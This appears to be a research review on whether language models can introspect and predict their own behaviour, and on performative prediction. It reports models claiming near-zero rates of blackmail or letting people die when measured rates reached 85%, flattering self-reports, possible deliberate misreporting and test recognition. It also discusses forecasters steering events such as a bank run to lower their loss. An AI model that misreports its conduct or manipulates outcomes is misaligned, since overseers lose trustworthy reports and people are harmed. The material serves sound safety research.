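1. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate.
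2. The description must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description.
3. The influence must be internal. A model that infers its state by reading its earlier output doesn't qualify.
4. The model must represent the fact that it is in that state, instead of just putting the state into words.

A model that calls itself a transformer because its training included that fact meets the first condition but not the second. The "Fuji" example meets the first condition if the model answers "u", and it meets the third because the model writes nothing before the letter. The experiment with changed behaviour suggests that it also meets the second. To test this directly, researchers could replace the model's internal pattern for "Fuji" with the one for "Everest" and check whether the answer changes to "v".

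The fourth condition is the hardest to establish. To get from "Fuji" to "u", a model needs to represent the word and its spelling, but not the fact that it would say "Fuji". Self-simulation could therefore let a model predict correctly, and even outperform M2, without representing anything about itself.

Lindsey tested for introspection by adding the activity pattern of a concept, such as text in capitals, to a model's hidden states and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before writing anything from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth condition is indirect.

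Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its hidden states were left alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected some of the real injections, but they also reported an injection in many of the cases where only the prompt had been changed. When they could choose between tampering with the text, tampering with the hidden states and no tampering, neither model reliably distinguished the two kinds of tampering. They may have noticed only that something was odd. The original test can't rule out that the Claude models did the same, but the researchers couldn't show that they did, because they had no access to those models' hidden states.

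### The 2026 replications

The most recent large comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models found no advantage for self-prediction. In that study, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to predict how an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, so the original names had evidently misled it.

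The researchers used thousands of such experiments to make claims of the form "this edit would change that behaviour". A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The predictor saw the conversation, including the target model's reply, and answered yes or no.

To test for privileged access, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on 23,944 claims about themselves and, separately, on the same number about the other. Each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself, on about 1,500 new claims about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama. At these sample sizes, each accuracy score has a margin of error of at least two points, so a small advantage for self-prediction could have gone unnoticed. But an advantage like the 13 and 17 points in the earlier study should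 have been obvious.

Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better just by reading the conversations. Much of the evidence therefore seems to be in the text, so privileged access can add less here than in the "Fuji" test, where the predictor sees only the prompt and has to work out the reply.

Karvonen and colleagues cite a contrary result by Li et al. (2026), who found privileged access in the same two models. Li et al. used a narrower task. The prompt contains a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and the model predicts whether its answer would change without the hint. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ but suggest two possible explanations.

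One possible explanation is that the effect is fragile. Binder and colleagues had found no advantage in a similar setting, though with GPT-4o and Llama 70B. Another is that a broad task needs more training data. A model may first have to learn how the target generally behaves, which an outsider can learn equally well, and only then start to use information that the outsider lacks. The first stage would be short with one kind of hint, but both models might not have finished it with thousands of different behaviours. Repeating the comparison with increasing amounts of data would test this, because the self-trained model should eventually predict better than the outsider.

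The evidence so far supports privileged access for some short answers after training, but not as a general ability. The available comparisons used either models from 2024 or small models with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show what the largest systems of 2026 can do, particularly if such systems can simulate longer replies before they start writing.

### What separate runs leave untested

These tests elicit the prediction and the answer in separate contexts, so they don't measure how the prediction affects the answer. This would still be true if a future model passed all of them, predicted its answers almost perfectly and easily beat a well-trained twin.

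A perfect score in the separate runs doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast in a shared text. Suppose a model's stories end in "blue" 40% of the time when no forecast appears. In a separate-context test, 40% is exactly the right prediction. Now suppose that announcing a probability *p* at the top of the story changes the actual probability to

*f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.8*p*.

If the model forecasts 40%, the actual probability rises to 52%, so a forecast that was correct in the separate runs is wrong here. The only fixed point is 100%. To find it, the model has to predict how its forecast changes what it writes, and predicting what it would write without a forecast isn't enough.

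Self-simulation doesn't automatically provide this. In the "Fuji" example, the model can process the quoted text as it stands because its prediction isn't part of that text. If it were, the model would have to simulate the continuation of a text that would be incomplete until the simulation finished. The model could try several predictions and look for one that stays true once it's in the text, or it could write any plausible prediction and then make it come true. Training on separate runs doesn't give the model practice at searching for such a prediction, or discourage it from choosing one and then fulfilling it.

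## Asking about "you" and about AI systems in general

A model that predicts the second letter of its reply "Fuji" has to work out one reply to one prompt. People who deploy a model more often want to know its habits, such as how often it gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer. These habits are rates over many situations, so the model can't predict them by simulating a single reply. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict such rates, and found that a model's predictions about itself are no more accurate than its predictions about AI agents in general.

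They measured nine kinds of behaviour in the summer of 2026, including bias, cheating on tests, lying under pressure and breaking rules. Their twelve entries come from six labs. Six are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run once with reasoning and once without. The predictions and the measured behaviour came from separate runs.

### One evaluation from start to finish

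In the sycophancy evaluation, Llama 3.3 70B answers 20 exam questions in each of 57 subjects. After each answer, the user insists that a different option is correct. Llama's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it then abandons.

The researchers asked Llama to predict this rate in several ways. First, they gave it only a description of the situation and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. Llama predicted 0 for every subject. They also asked the same question about "a capable AI assistant", and in the example they print, the answer was again 0. In a third version, they gave Llama each exam question with the user's objection, asked it to estimate the chance that it would change its answer, and averaged these estimates to get its prediction for the subject.

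The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the predictions follow the right pattern, regardless of their overall level. For example, if a model gives in on 10% of law questions, 20% of chemistry questions and 30% of history questions, predictions of 50%, 60% and 70% would score 1. Llama's predictions were all zero, so they contain no pattern and count as a score of 0. When Llama was shown the exact items, it scored +0.20. But the other models' average rate of giving in, which uses none of Llama's output, scored +0.37.

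### Changing the subject of the question

The table shows average correlations over all the models and evaluations.

| What the predictor sees | Model asked about "you" | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record) |
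| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

More information improved the score, but asking about "you" did not. If a model knew something specific to itself, its score should fall when the question is about AI agents in general, because that knowledge would no longer apply. With the exact items, switching from "you" to AI agents in general moved the score from +0.24 to +0.28, a difference small enough to be chance.

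The models also scored far better when they chose which of two situations they were more likely to act in than when they had to state a rate. They scored +0.22 on this forced choice when they were given only descriptions. The choice doesn't require a model to state how often it behaves badly.

The +0.35 comes from averaging many models' answers, and an average of noisy judgements usually beats a single one, so it isn't good evidence that other models individually predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself does. A fairer comparison takes each model's answers separately and correlates them with its own behaviour and with that of the other models. The correlations were +0.27 and +0.25, a self-advantage of +0.02. (This comparison leaves out constant predictions, which is probably why the +0.27 is above +0.24.) In the data used to develop the test, the advantage was concentrated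 in two evaluations, at +0.21 and +0.17. In the final test it fell to −0.11 and +0.03 on the same two, so the early signs of self-knowledge there were probably noise.

The general question may be a poor control, because a model asked what AI agents would do might imagine the situation, see what it would do itself and report that. It would then be using self-knowledge to answer both questions, so equal scores would not rule out self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found some evidence of this. They showed models exam questions and asked how well another, named model would do on them. The predictions fit the predicting model's own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21).

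They also rewrote the descriptions so that the word "you" appeared only in the final question, and the two versions still scored the same. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model can treat a situation as its own without being addressed. The +0.02 result answers it better, because if the models had mainly been relying on their own tendencies, their answers should have matched their own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, whichever question they were answering.

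The row with measured rates needs a similar check, since Claude Sonnet 4 might just be better at reading records. So the researchers had six models each read their own record and those of the other five. The models' predictions scored +0.24 from their own records and +0.25 from the others'. This suggests that the useful information was in the records, and that models were no better at reading the ones they had produced.

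### People and outside observers

The comparison with an outsider comes from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explaining their own behaviour often apply a common-sense theory about what usually causes such behaviour, rather than looking inward. An observer can apply the same theory.

In one of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked for their reasons, the students hardly ever mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Observers who had only heard about the experiment guessed which pairs would have an effect. Their guesses agreed with the students' own reports, and both predicted the real effects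 slightly worse than chance.

A second experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, shows why a correct report isn't enough either. Women read a job application in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers judged the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their judgement. For judgements of intelligence, their reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects. Observers who had never seen the application reached 0.98, presumably because people generally know that good grades suggest intelligence. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports had weak or negative correlations with the true effects (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the observers did no better.

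Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. This criterion is close to the definition of privileged access that Binder and colleagues tested by training a second model.

The human evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Each correlation was calculated from just five details, using averages over all the readers, so it can't show whether an individual reader knew what had swayed her. Critics have disputed the statistics, and one reanalysis of the job-application data concluded that the readers did have some access to their reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but found no research programme that had continued its work.

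The test of language models avoids the problem with averages because an experimenter can put the same model in the same situation many times and measure how often that model behaves a certain way. The task is also different, since Nisbett and Wilson's subjects explained why they had done something, while the models predicted how often they would do something. A person or a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

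### How much there was to know

A model can't show self-knowledge by predicting a behaviour that all models share. If every model finds the same exam subjects hard, general knowledge of AI systems is enough to predict which subjects a given model will find hard, and perfect self-knowledge wouldn't improve the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to the model.

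The researchers first estimated the noise ceiling, the best score a perfect predictor could get, because random variation in the measured rates could look like a difference between models. For each model and evaluation, they simulated pairs of repeated measurements and correlated the two. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation, because a perfect predictor's score is lowered by the noise in one measurement instead of two. If repeated measurements correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9. The researchers excluded results where the repeats correlated below 0.5. Self-prediction from the exact items reached a median of 27% of the ceiling.

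Next, they took the correlation *r* between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models. With *c* as the ceiling, the model-specific share is

1 − (*r*/*c*)².

If the other models' average predicts a model at 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the share of measurable variation specific to that model is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56.

The estimated share of predictable behavior that is specific to the model was about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.10 for cheating on a test, so failing to find self-knowledge on those evaluations means little. The share was about 0.97 for breaking company policy in τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service job at an airline, so a null result there should be much stronger evidence against self-knowledge.

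The test is also weakest there. An airline episode can run to 40 steps, with a simulated customer who keeps demanding something the policy forbids, and the model sees only the opening before predicting. Each airline correlation covers just seven situations. The question about "you" scored higher than the general question on this evaluation (+0.11 against −0.09) and on a related measure of how often the model passes the customer to a human (+0.22 against +0.02). Self-knowledge would produce this pattern, but the other models' answers about themselves did at least about as well (+0.24 and +0.21), and with so few situations per model, differences of this size could easily be noise.

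The most informative null result comes from DiscrimEval, which measures how an applicant's age, sex and race affect yes-or-no decisions about things like loans and parole. The model-specific share was 0.76, and the models saw everything that mattered to the decision. The models scored +0.26 both when asked about themselves and when asked about AI agents in general. Their answers added a little (+0.15) to what the other models' behaviour already predicted. That could be self-knowledge, or information in the items that the other models' average missed.

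Blandfort and Pawar point out that the share is only an upper bound on what a model could know about itself, because the model may be unable to report some of its stable quirks. The share also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

### The flattering bias

Asking about "you" changed the models' answers but did not make them more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them.

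Part of the reason may be that a model tends to state a policy ("I would not") when asked what it would do, and so puts the rate at exactly 0, but estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In 27% of paired answers about the same item, the model gave 0 for itself and a higher figure for AI agents in general. The reverse happened in 3%.

Models predicted less misbehaviour when the prompt described it explicitly. A Gemini model predicted that it would cheat on 75% of certain test questions, but its prediction fell to 0 when the prompt described cheating as picking a wrong answer for points. In another evaluation, models read full scenarios in which an AI system could blackmail someone or let a person die. They predicted that the rate of harmful behaviour would be almost exactly 0 in every scenario, but the measured rate was as high as 85% in some of the lethal ones.

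The models might be able to predict their behaviour but deliberately misreport it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method from survey research. They showed a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many of them it would engage in. By comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item, they could estimate the model's answer about that item without asking about it directly. These estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour, so they gave no sign of hidden knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their tests can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

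They recommend asking about AI agents in general, because it removes much of the bias without lowering the correlation. The advantage is less clear for anyone who needs an actual rate. With the exact items, the average size of the error was 24 points for the general question and 23 for the question about "you". Answers to the general question are too high in some cases and too low in others, which reduces the overall bias but doesn't make the individual errors any smaller. Given only a description, models overestimated the rate of cheating by 31 points when asked about AI agents in general and underestimated it by 2 when asked about themselves.

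### Larger models and longer tasks

The study did not find that the frontier models described their own behaviour more accurately than the smaller models did. Their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. That interval is wide enough to include a modest gain, so the study doesn't show that frontier models have stopped improving. With the exact items, the frontier models scored +0.36 and the smaller models +0.32. The frontier models' answers also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Reasoning improved the predictions of two of the three models, but it also improved their answers about AI agents in general.

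The comparison covers only the four evaluations that consist of short text exchanges. On the longer tasks, some frontier models never misbehaved. GPT-5.5, for instance, had a rate of 0 in every blackmail and lethal scenario. A prediction of 0 is correct for such a model, but the researchers had to leave these results out because a correlation requires variation. The score therefore can't distinguish a model that correctly expects to behave well from one that always denies it would misbehave. A model might also behave well only because it has recognised the test, which the study had no way to detect. In that case, even a correct prediction of 0 would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

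### Training on a model's own record

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to track its own habits, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models their habits directly, by fine-tuning each on its own measured behaviour. In each training prompt, the model saw several yes-or-no questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes". The correct answer was the model's recorded rate, for example 83.

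Training a model to predict its own behaviour creates a fixed-point problem, because training changes the weights that produce both the predictions and the behaviour. A model can learn the record of its past behaviour perfectly and still predict itself wrongly if it no longer behaves that way. The right target is the behaviour of the trained model, which doesn't exist until training is finished.

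An invented rule shows how this could work. Suppose that a model trained on a recorded rate *b* afterwards behaves at the rate

0.1 + 0.5*b*.

If the original record is 0.30, the trained model predicts 0.30 but acts at a rate of 0.25. The experimenter measures this new rate and trains the original model again, this time on 0.25, and it acts at 0.225. Training on 0.225 gives 0.2125. The gap between prediction and behaviour halves each time, from 5 percentage points to 2.5 and then 1.25, and the rates settle at 0.20, the solution of *b* = 0.1 + 0.5*b*. A model trained to predict 0.20 also acts at 0.20, so its prediction is correct.

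If a one-point change in the record moved behaviour by more than one point, the rounds might never settle, just as some corrections to self-counting sentences never do.

The researchers ran one round per model and scored it on the model's tendency to say "yes" regardless of content. They measured this tendency by comparing questions where "yes" affirms a behaviour with questions where "no" does. It varies a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI systems doesn't help much in predicting it. The first three columns of figures are correlations, and the last shows how much training changed the tendency itself, on a scale where 0.10 is 10 percentage points.

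| Model | Before training: predictions and own behaviour | After training: predictions and new behaviour | After training: predictions and old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

All four models learned to predict themselves better. Gemma's behaviour barely changed, and it came close to a fixed point in one round. The more a model's behaviour changed, the more its scores against the old and new behaviour differed, though four models are too few to establish a rule.

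Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, which changed most, partly describes the model it used to be. Their figures fit that description better for Qwen, whose predictions are closer to its old behaviour than to its new behaviour, while Llama's are closer to its new behaviour. One possible reason is that training Llama to state certain rates also moved its behaviour towards those rates. That would be a kind of compliance that works through the weights instead of the context. The study doesn't test this, and a single round of training can't show whether any of these models would settle if the training were repeated.

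The gains from training were also narrow. On DiscrimEval, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the other models' average behaviour, which doesn't depend on Gemma's self-reports, also predicted Gemma's behaviour better than before, by 0.12. Training had made Gemma more like the other models and therefore easier to predict, so at most 0.29 of the rise reflects better self-knowledge. On the sycophancy evaluation, the same training made Gemma's self-reports worse.

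Training on single replies, in the style of Binder and colleagues, didn't improve predictions about habits much either. It raised Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next reply from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its self-reports about habits only went from +0.18 to +0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model computes its next reply while it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect the prediction to something already there. They suggest that a rate over many situations isn't computed in any one run, so the model would have to memorise it as a separate fact for each kind of situation. One test would be to check whether a model's internal activity while it answers ordinary questions contains any trace of how often it gives that kind of answer.

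## Forecasts that help bring about what they forecast

A language model that announces a story's last word also writes the story, so it can help make its forecast come true. Most forecasts concern events that others bring about, but publishing a forecast can change those events too. Researchers have called this performative prediction since a 2020 paper by Juan Carlos Perdomo and others. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) collects everyday cases. If a bank's model gives a customer a high risk of default, the bank may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and the help makes the prediction less likely to come true. A navigation system can send so many drivers leaving a concert down one side road that the road stops being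 the fastest route.

When a forecast can affect the event it predicts, a forecaster rewarded for better forecasts may have a reason to influence that event. The research on this consists of theorems and small simulations. They show what a system would announce if it maximised a given score, but they aren't observations of language models.

### Why an honest forecast can score worse

Suppose a website publishes the probability *p* that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. People pledge more readily to a campaign that looks likely to succeed, so the actual probability becomes

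*f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

The only fixed point is 0.6. The website grades its forecaster by the quadratic loss, which is (1 − *p*)² if the campaign succeeds and *p*² if it fails. The expected loss splits into two parts:

*f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*² = (*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is largest when the chance is even and zero when the outcome is certain. If the forecast had no influence, *f*(*p*) would be constant and the forecaster could reduce only the error. Announcing the true probability would then be the only way to minimize the expected loss, which is what makes the quadratic loss a strictly proper scoring rule. Here the forecaster can also reduce the variance, by making the campaign more likely to succeed. Substituting 0.3 + 0.5*p* for *f*(*p*) gives an expected loss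 of 0.3 − 0.1*p*, which falls as *p* rises.

| Announced | Actual probability | Squared error | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The best-scoring forecast is therefore 1. The campaign then succeeds only 80% of the time, so the forecast is 20 points too high, but it still scores best because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

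Language models train on a different strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite loss if an event happens that the forecaster gave zero probability. Announcing 1 therefore risks an infinite loss, but the forecaster still has an incentive to exaggerate. With the same *f*, the best announcement is about 0.82, and the campaign succeeds about 71% of the time.

### The theorem and its limits

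*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. For any such rule and any value strictly between 0 and 1, there is some *f* that has that value as its only fixed point but for which another forecast scores better. Such an *f* exists even if we require that a change in the forecast always moves the probability by a smaller amount.

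The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true exactly. A strictly proper rule gives some forecasts a better expected score than others, because some outcomes are easier to predict. The proof then changes this world slightly, so that only the chosen fixed point remains exactly correct. The scores barely change, so a forecast that scored clearly better than the fixed point before still does, although it is now slightly wrong.

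A second theorem shows that such cases are normal. If nature draws *f* at random from a smooth and sufficiently varied family, the probability is zero that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. The quadratic loss shows why. If *α* is the slope of *f* at the best forecast, and that forecast isn't 0 or 1, it must satisfy

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *α*(*p* − ½).

At a fixed point the left side is zero, so the right side must be zero too. This happens only if the forecast has no influence at that exact point or the fixed point is exactly one half, and either would be a coincidence.

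The error can still be small, and a forecaster with very little influence has little reason to misreport. With the weaker influence *f*(*p*) = 0.48 + 0.2*p*, the fixed point is again 0.6, but the best forecast is about 0.633 and the actual probability about 0.607. If the slope of *f* is never more than *α*, then under quadratic loss the gap between the best forecast and the actual probability is at most *α*/2. If *α* is also below 1, the best forecast is within *α*/(2(1 − *α*)) of the fixed point. For the logarithmic score, the first bound is tighter, at about 0.22*α*.

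For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on how much a forecast can influence the event can choose a scoring rule that makes the forecast's error as small as desired. But every rule that achieves this has extremely uneven stakes. In the paper's illustration, a human expert would earn millions of dollars for accurate forecasts near two thirds and a few cents for accurate forecasts near one half. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high.

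With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this. For any rule the designer picks, there is a world with the same limit on influence where the error is at least a certain size, and that minimum is the same for every rule. This result applies to a forecast over several colours.

To see how large the errors might be, the researchers simulated worlds with five outcomes, in which the actual probabilities depended on the forecast through a random linear rule. Over 948 completed runs, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10. Moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another changes a forecast by about that much. The average depends on how the researchers generated these worlds, so we can infer little from it about how much any real forecaster influences outcomes.

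### A preference for predictable outcomes

When several forecasts would come true, they all have zero squared error and only the variance *p*(1 − *p*) differs. A forecaster who minimises the loss will then prefer the most predictable outcome.

The paper's example is a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank, knowing that depositors will read it. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with expected losses of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The forecaster never chooses 0.6, and has no preference between 0.1, which calms the depositors, and 0.9, which makes them empty the bank. If the highest fixed point were 0.95 instead, its loss would be about 0.05, and the forecaster would do best by causing the run. In general, a fixed point between two others never has the lowest expected loss of the three.

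A preference for a low loss is enough to lead a forecaster of this kind to harm the bank, even if it has no wish to. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, takes this worry to its extreme by noting that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. The argument concerns a very capable and influential system, and it assumes that the system chooses its forecasts by their expected score. Whether a system does that depends on its training.

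### Which training rewards influence

Suppose the crowdfunding forecaster currently announces 0.8, so that 70% of campaigns succeed. At each step, a learning procedure can treat the current results as fixed and adjust the forecast to fit them better. The slope of the loss is then 2(*p* − *f*(*p*)), which for this *f* equals *p* − 0.6. This is positive at 0.8, so the procedure lowers the forecast until it reaches 0.6, where the slope is zero.

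A procedure can also account for how changing the forecast would change the results. The slope of the loss is then −0.1 everywhere, so the procedure keeps raising the forecast until it reaches 1. Both cases use the same scoring rule and differ only in whether the learner gets credit for changing the outcome.

| Training procedure | Where it leads in the example |
|---|---|
| Retrain repeatedly on the latest results | 0.6 (starting from 1: 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on) |
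| Adjust the forecast after each result, treating the result as given | 0.6 |
| Try various forecasts and reinforce those that scored well | 1 |
| Estimate the average score of each forecast and announce the best one | 1 |

The first two procedures lead to a fixed point only under suitable conditions. Retraining can cycle forever, as it would for the café whose customers avoid crowds. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast and the details of the procedure determine which one the learner reaches, and the learner doesn't select that point for its low variance.

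In research on performative prediction, a forecast is called stable if it is the best forecast of the results it produces, and optimal if it has the lowest loss when each forecast is judged on the results it would itself produce. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check whether a forecast is stable using only the results that followed it, but to find the optimal one she must know how the world would respond to all the others. A learner that never varies its forecasts, and never sees the effects of anyone else's, gets no data showing that influencing the results can lower its loss.

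A developer can also reward influence over events by accident. Suppose she tests many learning algorithms, each of which treats outcomes as fixed, and keeps the one with the best total score. If some of them happen to steer events towards predictable outcomes, she will tend to keep one of those.

### The argument from pretraining

The text used in pretraining stays the same whatever the model predicts. In the notation above, *f* is constant in every training example, so its slope is zero. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model, therefore contains no term that rewards a prediction for changing the text.

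This also holds within a single document. The loss on later words can shape the model's internal activity at earlier positions, which may be how models learn to prepare a rhyme. But it can't reward the model for choosing an early word that makes the later ones easy to predict, because the document supplies the early word.

Many people conclude that a pretrained model is consequence-blind, meaning that its choice of output doesn't depend on what the output will cause. Hubinger and colleagues similarly assume that a pure predictor makes each prediction as good as possible and never uses an early one to make later ones easier, unless it is predicting someone who behaves that way. A consequence-blind model will still write persuasive lies when it continues a fraudster's email, because such emails contain them.

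A consequence-blind model can also make self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose it knows that people will read its answer, and it looks for a number that matches what it expects to happen after they read it. If it settles on a number, that number will be a fixed point. It may even settle on forecasting the bank run, but not because a bank run is easy to predict.

The argument has a gap, because pretraining doesn't reward the model for ignoring its influence either. A model might learn to announce what it expects to happen, or to announce whatever has the lowest expected loss. On text that already exists, the two rules always give the same answer, so pretraining can't distinguish them. They differ only when the forecast has influence, and in the crowdfunding case the first gives 0.6 and the second gives 1. The conclusion that the model learned the harmless first rule needs a further premise, such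 as that training tends to find the simpler rule. Hubinger and colleagues judge, but don't prove, that the simplicity of prediction as a goal makes it comparatively easy to train a model that really has that goal.

Hudson lists several ways a model could come to seek influence even though nobody trained it to. These ways, together with the later stages of training, suggest four places where the argument from pretraining could fail.

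As just described, a model trained only on historical data may behave differently once its input indicates that people will act on its forecasts. Testing the model on more historical data won't reveal the problem, because both rules would pass those tests.

A model might learn to predict well by internal search, comparing the expected scores of several candidate answers. If it can also predict how readers will react to each answer, this comparison will favour answers that make the world more predictable. A model that computes its answer directly makes no such comparison, so the argument depends on how models work inside, which the training objective alone doesn't determine.

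Language models now learn from web text that includes pages written by earlier models and people's reactions to those pages. Each training run still treats its text as given, so training on such text resembles repeated retraining and by itself rewards consistency rather than influence. Filtering the text can make the process reward influence. Suppose a developer has a model answer "yes" or "no" to whether campaigns will succeed, publishes the answers, and trains the next model only on those that came true. If a "yes" affects backers like an announced probability of 1 and a "no" like an announced probability of 0, then 80% of the "yes" answers and 70% of the "no" answers pass the filter. The filter therefore makes "yes" a little more common each round, although each training run looks like ordinary pretraining.

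Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning, the third procedure in the table, after pretraining. The model writes replies and receives a reward for each, and training makes replies like the higher-reward ones more likely. If the reward for the colour prompt depends on whether the first line matches the ending, training favours announcing the colour that the model can most reliably produce in the ending.

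Reinforcement learning is the most serious of these, because developers already use it and the incentive follows directly from the method. But the incentive arises only if the reward depends on something the model can influence. If a developer trains a model to forecast events whose outcomes are already settled, *f* is constant again and honesty gives the best score. If the reward comes from a rater who reads the reply, the model can gain by influencing the rater, which is a different problem from moving share prices. Whether models act on such incentives is a separate question for experiments.

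### Predictors that predict predictors

Hubinger and colleagues warn of another difficulty, which arises even for a perfectly consequence-blind model. A model that predicts text from the future, or from any time when AI systems write a lot of it, has to predict the output of those systems, possibly without its users knowing. Some of those systems may be the model's own copies or successors. To predict what a copy would write, the model has to predict what the copy would predict, and so on without end.

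A simple case shows that the regress can have a definite answer. Suppose people write "film" rather than "movie" in 60% of reviews, and half of next year's reviews will come from people and half from the model. If the model writes "film" with probability *p*, the overall share will be

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5*p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

This is the same formula as in the crowdfunding example, and the only self-consistent prediction is 60%, the human rate. The model can get close to that number by working through only a few levels of "what would my copy predict?", because each level matters half as much as the one before.

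The answer depends on the share of human text and on how people use the model. If the model always writes the word it considers more likely, there are two self-consistent predictions. If it predicts 80% for "film", it writes "film" every time, which produces 80%. If it predicts 30%, it writes "movie" every time, which produces 30%. If the model writes all the reviews and chooses words at the rates it predicts, every value is self-consistent and human usage has no effect.

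Hubinger and colleagues are concerned more with which systems the model imitates than with word choice. A model asked for a brilliant research paper from ten years in the future might conclude that an AI system probably wrote it, and produce what that system would write, including anything malicious. They propose prompts that make a human author more likely. However, a prompt can only supply evidence of human authorship, such as a date, a byline or a web address, and any of these could be false.

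### Forecasting each response separately

If a forecast changes the outcome through people's response to it, a forecaster can give a separate forecast for each response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose a forecast of many infections leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few infections leads it to do nothing, and many people are infected. No single forecast can then be correct, but a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it can be correct whatever the government does.

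This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the stated response, and no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. For example, if the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, forecasts conditional on government policy aren't enough. The researchers prove that when only the causal structure is known, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if these conditions hold.

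Even then, ordinary scoring can reward a false forecast. In an example that goes back to Othman and Sandholm, a user chooses between two actions, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. She takes whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster leads her to take the first action and has an expected quadratic loss of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, she takes the second, where an honest forecast of 25% has an expected loss of 0.19. The false forecast adds nothing to the forecaster's loss, because she never takes the first action and the forecast is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't prevent such problems in general.

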